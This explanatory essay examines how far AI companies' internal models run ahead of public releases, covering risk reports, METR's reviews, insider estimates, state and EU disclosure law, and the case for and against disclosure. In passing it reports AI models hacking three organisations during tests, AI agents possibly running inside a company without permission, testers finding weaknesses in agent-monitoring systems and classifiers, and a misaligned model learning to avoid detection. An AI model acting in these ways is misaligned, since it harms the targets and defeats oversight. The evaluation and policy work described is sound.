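Risk reports can reveal models that have no system card, but only after a delay. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE, and thezvi notes that each covers events up to a month before publication. A model that staff start using just after one report's cut-off could therefore go unmentioned for four to seven months. Many estimates of the public lag are about that long, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

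These reports contain few scores that outsiders can use for comparison. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* includes sections on the relevant models and their capabilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report's part on automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's own suites of AI research tests. METR was able to ask the company more than two dozen questions. Other readers can't run those tests on an open-weight model, so they can't work out how far behind it is.

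By August, Anthropic was having trouble measuring its best model even internally. Axios quotes the company as saying that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", which made it less confident in its assessment of Model 2. So even a company willing to publish a score for its best model may not have an informative one.

Public versions can also leave things out. Anthropic redacted parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview. For an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text if publishing it would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. METR saw the full text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. Its review is a useful check on the company's claims about risk, but it doesn't give readers the missing data.

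Companies also publish figures on how much their staff use AI. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Charnock and colleagues say Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. Neither figure gives a model's start date or its score. The share of code written by AI can rise without a new model if staff change their habits. A fourfold gain in staff productivity is also not the same as a fourfold AI R&D progress multiplier, which also reflects how long experiments take.

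Outsiders sometimes learn of an unreleased model because something went wrong. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. According to OPB's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), one of the models was an internal research test model, and the earliest incidents dated to April. The disclosure revealed that the research model existed but included no score for it.

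Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs to find the incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, complained that the company had not fully answered questions about which models and what period those runs covered. Surveys don't provide this information either. The company survey in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 16 questions on whistleblowing policies and only three on internal deployments.

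### What outside evaluators can see

METR has come closest to having the necessary data. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used them and the pace of progress. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, so METR could have compared the four companies' internal models with public ones at nearly the same time.

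The published report can't be used for that comparison, because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities. METR wanted to judge whether AI agents could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A start date may therefore have been redacted without any mention in the report.

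Participation was voluntary, and a company could withdraw without the public finding out. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced how hard it resisted redactions. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

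Pre-release tests are more common but cover less. METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Such a test shows that the developer had the model by the time of the test. A model that the developer doesn't plan to release, such as Model 2, need not go through one.

Britain's AISI has tested both Mythos Preview and open-weight models in cybersecurity, so it will be able to say when an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview on those tests. It will still depend on Anthropic for the date from which to measure the lag, and the result will apply only to cybersecurity. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI have also had access to non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. Their testers used this access to find ways round the classifiers, which improves safety but doesn't help measure the lag.

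In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies. An evaluator who works there for months could see when staff start using a new model, instead of learning about it from the next report. Whether the public benefits depends on what the evaluator is allowed to publish.

Both companies have had some outside scrutiny since then. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November.

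None of this clearly results from the September commitments. A METR employee had done a similar three-week test at Anthropic in March, and METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before September. The visits also tested monitoring systems, not the models' capabilities. A permanent evaluator with the right to publish dates and scores would be a much bigger change.

### How much more employees know

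People who work at AI companies see some of what outsiders miss. Buck tries to estimate this advantage in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay published by Redwood Research. He imagines a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn later, and asks how many months ahead it would have to see to be as useful for making AI go well as the private information he would get by working at a frontier AI company. His median guess is 2.5 months, close to the median view of the company staff he asked.

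The gap Buck describes covers everything he would find useful to know, so it differs from a release delay. He thinks the most important part is how companies train their models to behave and prevent misuse, followed by what the models can do. He compares employees with himself, a well-connected researcher who hears industry gossip, so most people are probably further behind. Employees mainly know about their own company, and the internal frontier may be at another.

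Buck thinks employees now know only slightly more than outsiders about capabilities, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. He contrasts this with the long wait for GPT-4 and with o1, which he says OpenAI kept secret for ten months, counting from the first reports of Q*.

Buck writes that Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview about a month after deploying the model internally, well before the public could use a model of the same class. Outsiders can therefore learn from early scores how far ahead a company is without having access to the model.

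Buck expects employees' advantage to shrink in the near term as competition shortens release delays, and then perhaps to grow. If one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put the company clearly ahead, it will have less reason to release its models. People in the industry might also gossip less. This scenario resembles the one in *AI 2027*, although Buck presents it only as a possibility.

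Estimates from insiders and close observers differ a lot. In April 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between a frontier capability first existing and its announcement. That is longer than the one to three months that documents support for ordinary releases, even though companies can announce a capability before they sell it. He may be counting from an earlier point, when a capability first appears in an experiment, and he lists no cases to support the guess. Neither his range nor Buck's estimate of 2.5 months should be treated as a measured delay when calculating the internal lag.

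### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use of AI models. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and already requires reports, while the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper compared the laws as they stood in January 2026 and found their provisions nearly identical. Both require large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and to submit confidential summaries of these risk assessments every quarter.

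| Document | Required by | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing risk, including from internal use | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yes |
| Transparency report before a third party gets a new model | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Anyone | Yes |
| Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | RAISE Act | An office of New York's Department of Financial Services | No |
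| Model Report when a model goes on the market | EU Code of Practice | EU AI Office | Not in full |

The public therefore gets a report on a particular model only when outsiders are about to get access to it. Regulators learn about internal use earlier, but the information they receive may not help measure the lag. The quarterly summaries cover risk, and neither state requires the underlying test data. A company could presumably write an adequate summary without saying when staff began using a model or how it scored on a public benchmark.

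A developer must review its risk assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". Developers also set their own criteria for when a changed model needs a new disclosure. If a company trains a model a little further every day, each change may be too small to report even if the total change is large.

Developers must register with New York before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and renew every two years, so the state will at least know whom to ask. California has no register. New York's register lists companies but not their internal models, and neither state has an independent way to check what a company reports.

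Both states also require reports of serious incidents. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 protects employees who work on such risks if they raise concerns, while Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. These rules would not reveal an internal model that causes no incident and worries no employee.

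The European Union's rules are more detailed but less clear about internal use. The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply. Signatories must write a Model Report when they put a model on the market. Charnock and colleagues point out that this report must describe how the model "has been used", including its use in developing other models. European regulators could therefore learn about a period of internal use after it ends, although the Code doesn't specify what companies must disclose about it.

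Commentators disagree about whether the Act covers a model that never goes on the market. Kwon and Casper think it usually does, because a company that builds a model into a system for its own use counts as having placed the model on the market. In May 2026, Pistillo still considered the question open. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and a company might claim this exemption for a model it uses only for AI research. Kwon and Casper argue that research to improve a commercial product should not qualify.

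Even if the Act applies to purely internal models, they expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their broader reading of the Act, since a model that counts as being on the market should arguably have a full Model Report too. Until regulators or a court settle the question, European law can't guarantee the information needed to measure the internal lag.

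A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. These would be more than enough to measure a model, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. The bill's main penalty for not complying is a ban on releasing models, which would not affect a company that keeps its model internal.

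### The case for disclosure

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues for much more openness. He expects the company that first builds AGI to keep it secret for months while using it to build stronger systems. Perhaps a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether those systems were safe, and they might miss a dangerous flaw that thousands of outside researchers could have found. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would make the decisions. Even if the systems were safe, that group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

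He used to think openness would make the race between developers worse. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can either way, and he expects China's government to find out through spying what developers keep secret. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies promise to publish their best internal scores once their models pass certain benchmark levels. He also wants at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to every model in internal use, and the public to see each company's argument that its models are safe. Giving researchers that access would turn internal models into restricted releases under the terms used for measuring lag. The published scores would be more useful for measurement. If a company dated its scores and covered enough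 fields, it would supply all three pieces of information without releasing any weights.

Others draw similar conclusions from later events. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* discusses the AI Futures Project's Plan A and argues for full openness about research, so that people can recognise dangerous practices and stop them. After METR's Frontier Risk Report, Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* called on Congress to make outside evaluation mandatory, which would prevent companies from silently withdrawing from it.

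In a more detailed proposal, Charnock and colleagues want companies to report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The reports would include internal models' scores on RE-Bench and on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Open-weight models can take these tests too, though the strongest models may soon score too high for the results to be informative.

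They don't ask when internal use began. They considered asking how long each model had been in use but gave this a lower priority than what the model does and how the company supervises it. That makes sense for managing risk, but a report every 90 days would leave the start date uncertain by up to three months. Ordinary release delays last only one to three months, so outsiders could not measure them from the reports unless companies added the start date.

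### The case against disclosure

The strongest security concern is that if a company describes exactly how it monitors its models or protects their weights, attackers can look for weaknesses in those safeguards, and a misaligned model might learn how to avoid detection. Disclosure could also expose trade secrets. Revealing a model's family could tell competitors about a new training run long before the model's release, and revealing how much computing power goes to internal research could show them the company's strategy. Competitors might respond by speeding up their own research.

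Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing only summaries and sharing sensitive details with regulators or evaluators under confidentiality agreements, though they acknowledge that this makes reports harder for the public to verify. They also think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later count against them. But that can only happen if someone discovers that the record is misleading, which is least likely for a model that never leaves the company.

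Disclosure can also have bad effects inside a company. Staff may examine their own practices less closely if they have to publish whatever they find. If a competitor discloses weak safeguards, a company might also use them to justify its own.

Kokotajlo's argument that adversaries will know anyway applies better to a powerful state than to other rivals. An open-weight developer or a smaller American company may have no spies at OpenAI. A published score would reveal much less to it than a published method, but could still help it narrow the lead.

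Most of these objections are weaker against disclosing old dates, which are enough to measure the internal lag of today's open-weight models. For Kimi K2.6, for example, we don't know when a developer first had a model that good. Google could now publish when it first had Gemini 3 Pro without revealing how it built the model or what it is working on today, and the other leading developers could do the same.

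Companies could publish such dates after a fixed delay, along with scores on a few standard tests. They would need to include models they never released, since those may have reached a level first. An evaluator would still have to check the records, and measuring how far ahead the internal frontier is today would require current scores.
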